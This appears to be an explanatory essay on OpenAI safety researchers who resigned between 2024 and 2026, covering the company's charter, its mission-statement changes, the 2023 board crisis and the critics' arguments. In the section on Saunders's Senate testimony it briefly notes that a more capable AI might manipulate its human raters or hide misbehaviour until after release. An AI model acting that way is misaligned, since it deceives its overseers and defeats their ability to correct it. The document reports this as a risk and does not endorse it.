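# Departing AI safety researchers and the stated missions of their employers

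## The companies, their stated missions and the idea of immanent critique

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that train some of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. Along with Google DeepMind and a few others, they are called frontier AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ researchers to make these models safe, and both have told the public that safety is a large part of why they exist. Since 2024, some of these researchers have resigned, first from OpenAI and later from Anthropic, and have said publicly that their employer was failing to do what it had promised. Many of them worked on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend.

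Unlike most critics of the industry, the departing researchers mostly judged their employers by the companies' own documents. A company criticized for the electricity it uses or the jobs it may destroy can reply that it never promised to avoid those things. The researchers' complaints concern commitments the company had put in writing. To judge their complaints, one therefore needs to know what the documents contain, how firmly the company had bound itself to them, and who could enforce them. OpenAI has the longest record of such commitments. Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees, has made its own.

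### A charity in charge of a company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. According to Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, the original idea was to give the findings away rather than profit from them. The founders soon learned that the most impressive AI systems also needed the most compute, the computing power used to train and run them. Paying for it was a problem because a nonprofit cannot raise money by selling shares.

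In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn a capped return on their stakes in the company. For first-round investors the cap was 100 times their investment, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the board's directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to its Charter came before their own financial interest, which the paperwork stated in a large purple box at the top.

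Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had put in more than $13 billion by 2024, Ebrahim recounts, without getting a seat on the board. On paper, a handful of directors who owed the investors nothing could overrule them. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the form that most American charities must file each year, lists two employees and three voting directors at the nonprofit. The arrangement lasted until October 2025, when a restructuring removed the cap on returns and left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the stock and the right to appoint the company's directors.

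### November 2023

The board used its authority over the chief executive once, on Friday 17 November 2023, when four of its six members removed Altman from his post and from the board, and removed Brockman as chairman. The four were Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was removed because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work. The directors cited the mission and their responsibility to preserve the Charter's principles, but gave no example of what Altman had concealed or misstated. According to Fortune (2023), the company told staff over the weekend that the cause was a breakdown in communications and was unrelated to malfeasance or to its safety practices.

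Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) recounts what followed day by day. On Sunday Microsoft said that it would hire Altman and Brockman. On Monday employees circulated an open letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. By evening more than 700 of the company's roughly 750 people had signed it, including Sutskever. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. The new board gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat.

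The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to review Altman's firing, attributed it to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but also that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, so its conclusion deserves some weight. But the public has only the summary, which came from a board formed under the settlement with Altman. According to Tech Brew, which summarised an investigation by the *New Yorker* in April 2026, the review never produced a written report.

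The directors' later accounts fit the finding about trust, although they make the line between trust and safety look rather artificial. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Fortune, 2024). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, describes Altman misstating to the board which features of GPT-4 had passed a safety review. The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI opened in late April 2026, and more accounts followed under oath in May. Toner testified about a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and said that he had later signed the staff letter to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.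 CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) covers all this testimony. Mira Murati, who had stood in as chief executive during the crisis, also described Altman as deceptive at times, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

If a chief executive misreports a safety approval, the board loses both its trust in him and its means of checking safety. So WilmerHale's conclusion that no dangerous product triggered the firing is compatible with Toner's view that the directors could no longer do their job.

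For the researchers who resigned in the following years, the outcome probably mattered more than the cause. OpenAI had told investors, staff and the public that a board without financial interests could put the mission first. When the board tried to use that power, it gave way after about four days, partly because the directors had moved fast, warned nobody and explained very little. Still, anyone at OpenAI who thought the company was drifting from its promises now had reason to doubt that the board would, or could, do much about it.

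### What OpenAI promised

The fullest statement is the OpenAI Charter of April 2018, which sets out the company's principles in about a page. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and the Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter groups OpenAI's commitments under four headings. Under the first, OpenAI promises to use its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". The same section says "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is the legal obligation of someone who manages another's affairs, such as a trustee, to act in that person's interest. Under the other three headings, OpenAI promises to do the research needed to make AGI safe, to stay at the leading edge of AI capabilities because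 it believes safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence, and to cooperate with other institutions.

OpenAI's most unusual commitment was to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for precautions. A typical trigger for the commitment might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

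On a close reading, the clause binds OpenAI quite little. OpenAI itself would decide whether the rival was value-aligned and how near it was to success. The odds and the two years are only an example, and the specifics are left to case-by-case agreements. Microsoft may also have had the power to block a merger from early on. According to Tech Brew's summary, Dario Amodei, then a safety lead at OpenAI, made this clause his chief safety demand during the 2019 deal with Microsoft, and discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. This account calls for some caution because it comes from Amodei's own notes and he now runs a competitor, Anthropic, though he wrote the notes while he worked at OpenAI.

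The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but Altman had published a second set of principles in April. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The list omits the Charter's fiduciary duty and its offer to stop competing. The closest equivalent to that offer is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further. Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why the principles change. He did not explain how they relate to the Charter, so a critic who wants to hold OpenAI to its principles has to choose between the two sets.

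#### The word "safely"

A second source is the nonprofit's tax return, which has a field for the organisation's mission. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the tax authority can use this field to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. He compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 and found six different wordings.

In 2016 OpenAI's stated goal was to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity as a whole, to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly. It dropped the promise of openness in 2018. In 2021 it said it would develop and deploy safe AI itself, rather than help the world build it. In 2022 it added the word "safely", making its mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its tax return for 2024, OpenAI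 removed nearly all of this text and left a single sentence saying that its mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Altman signed that return on 17 November 2025, exactly two years after the board fired him.

Ebrahim, who first drew wide attention to the deletion, reads it as a signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. Gioino (2026) wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing, but the texts reprinted in that article show that the word was there for only two years. Every filing before 2024 did include some reference to safe AI technology, so the mission field did lose its last mention of safety.

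There are other reasons not to make too much of the missing word. The phrase "safely benefits humanity" still appears in the same 2024 return, where the nonprofit describes its programmes. The short sentence also gives the mission as the Charter stated it in 2018, and it matches the charitable purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes. Gioino also reports OpenAI's explanation that the wording changed but the goal stayed the same.

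The loss of the other phrase seems more revealing. Every year from 2016 to 2023, OpenAI told the tax authority that it was not constrained by a need for financial return. It dropped that statement from the filing it made weeks after converting to a more ordinary company with uncapped returns. Ebrahim's best argument is also about accountability rather than motive. A company may be careful or careless whether or not its mission mentions safety, but leaving safety out makes it harder for anyone to hold the directors to it.

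#### The commitments of 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's promises became more specific. On 21 July seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased models against theft, let outsiders report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish what their systems can and cannot do. Most of these commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies signed no contract and faced no government penalty for breaking the commitments.

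In the same month OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to its new Superalignment team, which was to learn how to control AI smarter than people. In December it published its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under the first version OpenAI would score each new model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. It would release a model only if the score, with safeguards in place, was medium or lower, and continue developing one only if the score was high or lower. It would repeat the tests at least every time a model's effective compute doubled. OpenAI described the framework as a living document, and in April 2025 it revised the framework, dropping persuasion from the list and reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor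 released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

#### Which promises can anyone test?

It would be much easier to catch OpenAI breaking some of these promises than others. A breach is easier to identify if the promise names a quantity, a date, and someone to whom OpenAI owes it. A quantity makes it possible to tell a shortfall from a difference of opinion, a date settles when a delay has become a failure, and a definite recipient has standing to complain.

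| Promise | Quantity | Date | Owed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018: primary duty to humanity | None | None | Everyone |
| Charter, 2018: stop competing and assist a safer rival | Better-than-even odds, as an illustration | Two years, as an illustration | An unnamed rival |
| Mission in the tax returns | None | None | The public, with the tax authority watching |
| Capped returns, 2019 | 100 times the investment in the first round | From the first investment | The nonprofit, by contract |
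| White House commitments, July 2023 | None | Testing before release | The US government, without penalty |
| Superalignment pledge, July 2023 | 20 percent of compute | Four years | In effect, one team |
| Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Risk levels that block release or development | Before release, and at each doubling of compute | Nobody in particular |

The grandest promises are the hardest to check. It is hard to imagine a fact that would prove OpenAI had breached its duty to humanity, since almost any decision, including a decision to hurry, can be defended as benefiting humanity. The promises that can be checked are much narrower.

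Even when a promise is definite, only insiders may be able to check whether it has been kept. Outsiders cannot see how OpenAI divides its compute or what happened in a safety test, which is why the testimony of former staff is valuable. A precise promise also doesn't necessarily last. The cap on returns no longer exists, although it had a number, a contract and a beneficiary.

### Immanent critique

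Philosophers use the term "immanent critique" for criticism that judges something by its own standards. The term is an analyst's label that the departing researchers did not use of themselves, but there is a literature on what such criticism can do and where it is weak.

The idea of immanent critique goes back to Hegel, who argued that every form of knowledge already contains a standard for judging itself, so the critic need not bring one from outside. Marx kept this starting point but looked for contradictions within a society and tried to explain them by who dominates whom. *What is Immanent Critique?*, by the philosopher Titus Stahl (2013), sets out the options for a present-day critic. External critique applies a standard that the critic has justified independently, such as a theory of justice. Internal critique compares the participants' behaviour with their own view of what they are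 doing. Stahl's example is a country whose foreign-policy makers believe they are devoted to human rights while its actions show no regard for them.

Stahl reserves the term "immanent critique" for a more ambitious kind of criticism, which judges both behaviour and professed ideals by norms that lie deeper in the practice itself. Procyshyn (2026), in *Titus Stahl, Immanent Critique*, a review of Stahl's book, calls this the "immanent normativity" of social practices. Rahel Jaeggi, another German philosopher, draws a similar line between internal and immanent criticism. Others use "immanent critique" more loosely, for any criticism that judges an institution by the standards it professes. The looser sense better fits what the AI researchers did, most of which Stahl would call internal critique. His objections to internal critique therefore apply directly to them.

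Immanent critique has three limits. First, many people do wrong without being inconsistent, and this kind of critique does not apply to them. A company that had never promised safety, for example, would have nothing to answer for. Second, some practices are better than the ideals of the people who take part in them. Third, and most seriously, a gap between ideals and conduct does not show which of the two should change. An institution can close the gap by behaving better or by professing less. OpenAI's tax returns show how easy it is to profess less. Whatever the motive, nobody can now quote the mission statement in the latest filing against a decision to put financial returns first.

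However, an institution usually loses something by giving up its professed ideals, because they are useful to it. Stahl discusses the American political theorist Michael Walzer, who observed that norms serve to legitimise power and so must make a practice look better than it is. Critics can then judge the practice by those norms. OpenAI's mission has helped it to recruit staff and to keep a charity's tax status, and the company would lose something by openly abandoning it. How much it would lose, and who could impose that loss, are empirical questions.

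In its simplest form the criticism has four steps:

1. A professed standard: the institution has committed itself to something.
2. A practice: this is what it actually does.
3. A gap: the practice falls short of the standard.
4. A demand: the institution should therefore change in a particular way.

An opponent can dispute any of the four steps, as the case against Altman illustrates. The standard was that the nonprofit's board governs all of OpenAI's activities for the sake of the mission. The practice, if Toner is right, was that the company launched its most important product without telling the board. The gap was that directors cannot govern what they do not know about, and the demand was for a new chief executive. Someone defending Altman could attack the first step by answering that the Charter contains no rule about announcing products to the board. Toner would then have to reply that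 a duty to oversee implies a right to know. WilmerHale in effect attacked the last step by accepting that trust had broken down but denying that this made removal necessary.

The example also shows a limit of the concept. Stahl points out that complaining about a friend's lateness is social criticism only if the lateness belongs to a shared practice, not if it comes from the friend's own habits. Much of the directors' case against Altman concerned his personal honesty. The researchers who left afterwards had to show that OpenAI as an organisation was neglecting its promises. This is harder to establish, and a new chief executive would not necessarily fix the problem.

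### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named the two main options for a member of an organisation who reaches such a conclusion. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee quits. Voice means trying to change the organisation from within, by complaint, argument or protest. Loyalty, in Hirschman's account, makes people slower to leave and more inclined to speak up first.

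Leaving and complaining affect each other. Where leaving is easy, fewer people complain. The members who care most about quality tend to be among the first to leave, and they are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. But management listens more carefully to people who might leave. The staff letter of November 2023 is an especially clear example. About 700 people demanded a change and threatened to walk out together, and the threat was credible because Microsoft was ready to hire them. Although the old board had the legal authority, it gave way within two days.

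A safety researcher who disagrees with the company's direction has much less leverage. Such researchers are few, and a company in a hurry may not much mind losing people who want it to slow down. If they leave quietly, the company also loses some of its strongest internal advocates for keeping its promises.

Hirschman considered people who leave an organisation and keep objecting from outside. He thought this made most sense when the organisation produces something nobody can escape, such as a government's foreign policy. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it, and so has a reason to keep arguing. The researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 were in much the same position, because they expected AGI to affect everyone, including former employees. Several of them published their reasons for leaving.

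## What safety researchers said when they left OpenAI

Between early 2024 and February 2026, at least eight people who had worked on safety or policy at OpenAI left and gave their reasons publicly. Their complaints differed, though press coverage tended to treat them as a single protest. Some accused OpenAI of failing to do what it had said it would. Others said that no company was ready for AGI, which could be true even if OpenAI had kept all its promises.

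### Jan Leike's thread

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, led the Superalignment team with Sutskever. Both left in the same week of May 2024. At first Leike posted only "I resigned". On 17 May, the day after his last day at work, he explained his resignation in a thread on X. *OpenAI: Exodus*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints the thread in full.

Leike began by writing that he loved his team, and he listed its achievements, including InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human ratings of its answers. He said he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to research how to control AI systems much smarter than people. But he wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that they had finally reached a breaking point.

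He wanted the company to put much more of its "bandwidth" into preparing for the next generations of models, through work on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, robustness against attack, alignment, confidentiality and societal impact. These problems were hard, he wrote, and "I am concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there". He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Most newspapers quoted his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

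Leike judged OpenAI by its own mission, though he did not cite the Charter or any other document. He described the company as carrying a responsibility on behalf of all of humanity, which is close to the Charter's fiduciary duty. He wrote that only by putting preparation for AGI first "can we ensure AGI benefits all of humanity", which is almost word for word the mission. He argued that OpenAI's priorities were wrong for a company with that mission.

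The thread offers little evidence. Only the claim about a shortage of compute could be checked against the company's records, and a member of the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI had often refused its requests for compute. Leike gave no example for the charge about products, but the release of GPT-4o that same week was a possible one. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, cited unnamed sources who said that staff had nine days to test its safety. Leike was an executive and had argued with the leadership directly, so his account of its priorities deserves considerable weight. But he also ran the team that lost the argument, and heads of research teams seldom think they have enough resources.

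He ended by writing that "OpenAI must become a safety-first AGI company". He told the remaining employees to "learn to feel the AGI", an in-house phrase for taking seriously that such systems are coming, and to act with the gravitas their work called for. He believed they could deliver the change of culture that OpenAI needed, and wrote that he and the world were counting on them.

Leike appealed to the conscience of OpenAI's staff. He did not ask for a law, a new board or a new chief executive, and Mowshowitz noticed that he never mentioned Altman. Addressing the staff made some sense, given the power they had shown in November 2023, but they had used it to bring Altman back, and an appeal to conscience gives nobody a specific thing to do. Staff could also easily accept the appeal without the criticism. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon quoted the closing lines of Leike's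 thread with approval but added that he did not endorse the rest.

### Sutskever's statement of confidence

Sutskever's farewell, posted a few days earlier, was much more positive. He called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and expected the company, led by Altman, Brockman, Murati and his own successor as chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to produce AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

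The team's two leaders gave opposite forecasts within days of each other. Leike's deserves more weight, mainly because he gave reasons and Sutskever gave none. Sutskever's words also fit badly with his conduct. He had voted to fire Altman in November and afterwards seemed to disappear, as *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) recalled. After leaving, he founded his own company to work on safe AI. People are generally polite when they resign, and OpenAI was pressing leavers to sign agreements not to criticise it. Sutskever may still have meant what he wrote, since someone can distrust a chief executive and think that the company's researchers will manage anyway.

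### The reply from Altman and Brockman

Altman first replied briefly that Leike was right that "we have a lot more to do" and that OpenAI was committed to doing it. On Saturday 18 May, he and Brockman published a longer note, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces in full.

They began with OpenAI's record, writing that the company had shown the world what larger models could do, called for international governance of AGI before the idea was popular, helped develop the science of testing AI systems for catastrophic risks, and laid the foundations for releasing powerful systems safely. As an example of safe release, they cited GPT-4, which took a great deal of safety work before it came out and which OpenAI had kept improving as it learned from how people used and abused it. But they wrote that the future would be harder than the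 past, and that safety work had to keep increasing to match the stakes of each new model. They said OpenAI had adopted the Preparedness Framework to make this systematic.

In the rest of the note, Altman and Brockman said they expected people to use single chatbots less and systems that combine several models and tools more, including to act on their behalf. They wrote that making these systems safe would take "an enormous amount of foundational work", including on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer easily check. They did not know when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for releases, and wrote that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Because nobody can imagine every scenario in advance, they wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, world-class security and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They said there was no proven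 playbook for reaching AGI, so the company would have to use experience as a guide.

This contains an implicit answer to Leike, who had treated safety and products as competing priorities. In their view, a company learns how to make AI safe largely by releasing products, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes OpenAI's general strategy as putting the technology into many people's hands so that they get used to it and quickly expose its flaws. If the strategy is sound, a company that held back its products to think about future systems would end up knowing less about safety.

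The disagreement is then about whether lessons from today's models apply to much more capable ones. OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team because it thought they might not. William Saunders, who worked on the team, explained the worry to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024). Developers train current systems by having people reward behaviour that appears right. A more capable system might find new ways to manipulate those people, or hide its misbehaviour until after its release. In that case, feedback from deployment may come too late.

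Altman and Brockman did not mention the Superalignment team or its compute in their note. Mowshowitz thought the note contained no new information, and he could not find any even with help from OpenAI's chatbot. This is a little harsh, because Altman and Brockman do accept that releases might be delayed. But they name no model, date or level of safety, so nobody could show that OpenAI had gone back on this.

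### Kokotajlo and Saunders: lost trust

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024, a month before Leike. He wrote in an online profile that he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly "around the time of AGI". He gave up equity worth most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI.

Kokotajlo was more specific in an interview with Sharon Goldman of Fortune, published in August as *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). He judged OpenAI against a plan that he said he and others had shared in 2022. Under that plan, AI companies would study the long-term risks of AGI, voluntarily commit to respond if their models crossed dangerous thresholds, and offer the results to lawmakers as a template for regulation. In August 2024, OpenAI came out against SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models.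 Kokotajlo said this was "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI opposed the bill. The weak point in Kokotajlo's argument is that it holds OpenAI to a plan that some employees believed in, which is not a promise by the company. OpenAI could also reply that it still favoured regulation, but at the federal level, to spare companies a patchwork of state laws. Saunders's answer, reported by Gary Marcus in *Scoop*, was that if OpenAI had been acting in good faith, it could have proposed amendments months earlier, such as a clause ending the California law once a similar federal law existed. In a joint letter about the bill, quoted by The Decoder, Kokotajlo and Saunders said they had left the company because they no longer trusted it to develop its AI "safely, honestly, and responsibly".

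Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. He felt that Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since November 2023, but said he had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

Saunders had left earlier still, on 15 February 2024, after three years at the company. When people asked him why, he answered "no comment". He later told a podcast that he had not wanted to work for "the Titanic of AI", according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. By August he had told Marcus that he had lost faith that OpenAI would honour its safety commitments. Two other former employees, who would speak only off the record, also told Marcus that OpenAI had not kept its promises.

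In September Saunders testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, where lying would have been a crime. He compared OpenAI's public assurances about security with what he had seen inside the company. He said that for long periods, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. This is probably the most concrete allegation in the resignation statements, because it concerns a named model and a specific kind of failure, and OpenAI's own security staff would know whether it is true.

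Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous capabilities but said, without giving examples, that it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He asked the senators for legal protection and a clear point of contact for employees who report problems, testing by outsiders before and after a model's release, and an independent oversight body. He had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own, and he said that the pressure to move fast applied to the entire industry. He was arguing both that OpenAI had fallen short of its word and that no company under that pressure should be left to regulate itself.

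### Gretchen Krueger

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, gave notice on 14 May 2024 and announced it on X eight days later. Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024) presented her as echoing Leike and Sutskever. However, Sutskever had not voiced any concerns in public, and Krueger had resigned a few hours before she heard that either man was leaving.

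Her concerns only partly overlap with Leike's. The Mainstream quotes her as wanting OpenAI to improve "foundational things" such as decision-making, accountability, transparency, documentation and the enforcement of its own policies. She also wanted it to use its own technology more carefully and do more about the effects on inequality, rights and the environment. Someone who doesn't believe AGI is possible could share all of these concerns. She judged OpenAI more by general standards of good management than by its own promises.

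Fortune (2024) interpreted Krueger as suggesting that OpenAI was sowing division among its ethics, safety and governance teams. But her sentence was about how "tech companies in general" can weaken the people who try to hold them accountable, so it at most hinted at a criticism of OpenAI.

### Brundage, Campbell and Adler: nobody is ready

Miles Brundage left in October 2024 after more than six years, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. This is much milder in context than in later accounts of OpenAI's troubles, which often quote it as an indictment. He used "ready" to mean able to develop, release and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and for people's benefit, and he did not think OpenAI's leaders would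 dispute the point. He treated whether the company was on track to be ready in time as a separate question and left it open, saying only that the remaining gaps were substantial and that recent additions to the board were a step in the right direction.

Most of Brundage's reasons for leaving concerned his own work. OpenAI's limits on publishing had become too much for him, although he thought some limits reasonable and had helped write the company's policies. He wanted to be, and to seem, less biased. He had also already told the executives and the board what he thought they needed to do. Altman commented on a draft of the essay, and Brundage advised most people who could work at OpenAI to do so. Meyer suggests that Brundage may also have left because OpenAI had gradually narrowed his job and handed parts of it to senior newcomers. This is a guess, and Brundage did not respond to Meyer's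 questions.

The essay also explains why careful companies might still behave carelessly. Because companies cannot verify how safe their rivals are being, each suspects that the others are cutting corners, or soon will, and has a reason to do the same. Brundage said he was not singling out OpenAI. If he is right, better behavior by OpenAI alone would not solve the problem. He therefore directed many of his proposals at governments, including proper funding for the US AI Safety Institute. He wrote to his colleagues that OpenAI "won't make the right decisions if we succumb to groupthink", according to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*.

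Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage on policy, left a few weeks after him. In a farewell message, she told colleagues that she could not see a place for her kind of work inside the company now that Brundage was gone and his team dissolved. She said some of the changes over the past year had "unsettled" her, but did not say which. She reminded her colleagues that the mission "is not simply to 'build AGI'", since AGI also has to benefit humanity, presumably because she thought some of them were acting as if building it were enough. She also asked them to take seriously that current safety methods might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

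Steven Adler, who had led safety work on product launches, announced in January 2025 that he had left. Fortune (2025) quotes him as "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and wondering whether humanity would last until he raised a family or retired. He blamed the race more than the company. He said the industry was stuck in "a really bad equilibrium", a situation that no participant can escape by acting alone, because even if one company wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival was written for this kind of race, but Adler's description suggests that nobody was relying on it by 2025.

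Three months later, Adler did accuse OpenAI of going back on its word. He was happy overall that it had updated its Preparedness Framework, but said it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models specially trained to perform better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Adler didn't need inside knowledge to make this complaint, since anyone can check it by comparing the two versions of the document.

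### Zoë Hitzig and advertising

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 as the company began to test advertisements in ChatGPT. Her decision, which she explained in an essay in the *New York Times*, had little to do with AGI. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that a company dependent on advertising would come under pressure to exploit what it knew about them. She did not object to advertising as such.

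OpenAI had published its own principles for the advertisements, including that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig expected the company to follow these principles at first but break them later, as she thought Facebook had done with its early promises about users' data. She did not report that OpenAI had already broken any of them. She proposed other ways to pay for the service, and independent control over how the company uses people's conversations.

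| Who | Did they accuse OpenAI of breaking its word? | Whom they asked to act |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders | Yes, on security and safety commitments | Congress |
| Kokotajlo | Yes, on a plan shared in 2022 | Lawmakers |
| Leike | In effect, by measuring it against its mission | OpenAI and its staff |
| Krueger | Only by implication | OpenAI |
| Brundage | No | Mostly governments |
| Campbell | Only by implication | OpenAI's staff |
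| Adler | Not on leaving, but in April 2025 | The industry and governments |
| Hitzig | She predicted that it would | OpenAI |

The people who had lost trust in OpenAI had all resigned by May 2024, and those who left later that year spoke of the company more gently. Brundage and Campbell, who were in the later group, worked on policy, where an outsider can still do useful work and benefits from good relations with the company. OpenAI offered Brundage funding and early access to its models, and he had not decided whether to accept when he published his essay. Leike and Saunders, who left earlier, had worked on a technical project that depended on OpenAI's computers, and they had seen it run short of computing power. Fear of the exit agreements probably does not explain the later group's gentler tone, since OpenAI had relaxed its ban on criticism by the summer.

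### How many left

The best-known figure comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and said people were "sort of individually giving up". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate about the risks, but did not offer another number.

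The estimate comes from Kokotajlo, a critic who had left four months earlier, and it depends on who counts as working on AGI safety. It is still plausible, because Goldman's article and a list Mowshowitz had published in May together name fifteen people, about as many as Kokotajlo's figures imply. Not all of them left in protest. OpenAI had fired two, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, and Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone's reasons.

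The claim also became broader as others repeated it. By October, Meyer was writing that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had gone. Kokotajlo had not counted the people who make current products safe. He also said that some of the AGI safety researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar work.

### The dissolved teams

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. The news came out on 17 May, the day of Leike's thread. In October 2024, OpenAI broke up Brundage's AGI Readiness team. Its economists went to work under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other staff joined various teams. Some of its projects went to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, which Altman had announced on 25 September. OpenAI disbanded that team in February 2026.

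According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the Mission Alignment team had seven employees and its purpose was to promote the company's stated mission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it the successor to Superalignment, but it did not take up the technical problem that Leike and Sutskever had worked on. When OpenAI disbanded the team, Achiam became "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reported that a spokesperson described the change as a routine reorganisation and said the others were doing similar work elsewhere in the company, but could not say exactly where.

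Some prominent AI researchers would see little harm in any of this. Goldman writes that in 2024 Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought AGI was decades away and the talk of danger to humanity was overblown. OpenAI could not easily defend itself that way, because it had told the public that AGI was its purpose and could be dangerous. The journalist Timothy Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was not worried about such risks and was not upset to see the Superalignment team go. But since Altman claimed to be worried, Lee wanted to know whether Altman had changed his mind, thought the team had the wrong approach, or would give its resources to a new effort.

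OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the Superalignment group more deeply across its research teams to help it reach its safety goals, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024). Several AI safety experts told The Information that this was not a bad idea and that keeping the team separate might have been a mistake from the start, partly because separation can create conflict between safety researchers and everyone else. Safety researchers who build a model alongside their colleagues can influence it while it is still easy to change. InstructGPT supports this argument, since it came from Leike's alignment team and helped make OpenAI's products usable.

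In 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. According to The Next Web, critics responded that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to delay or block a product.

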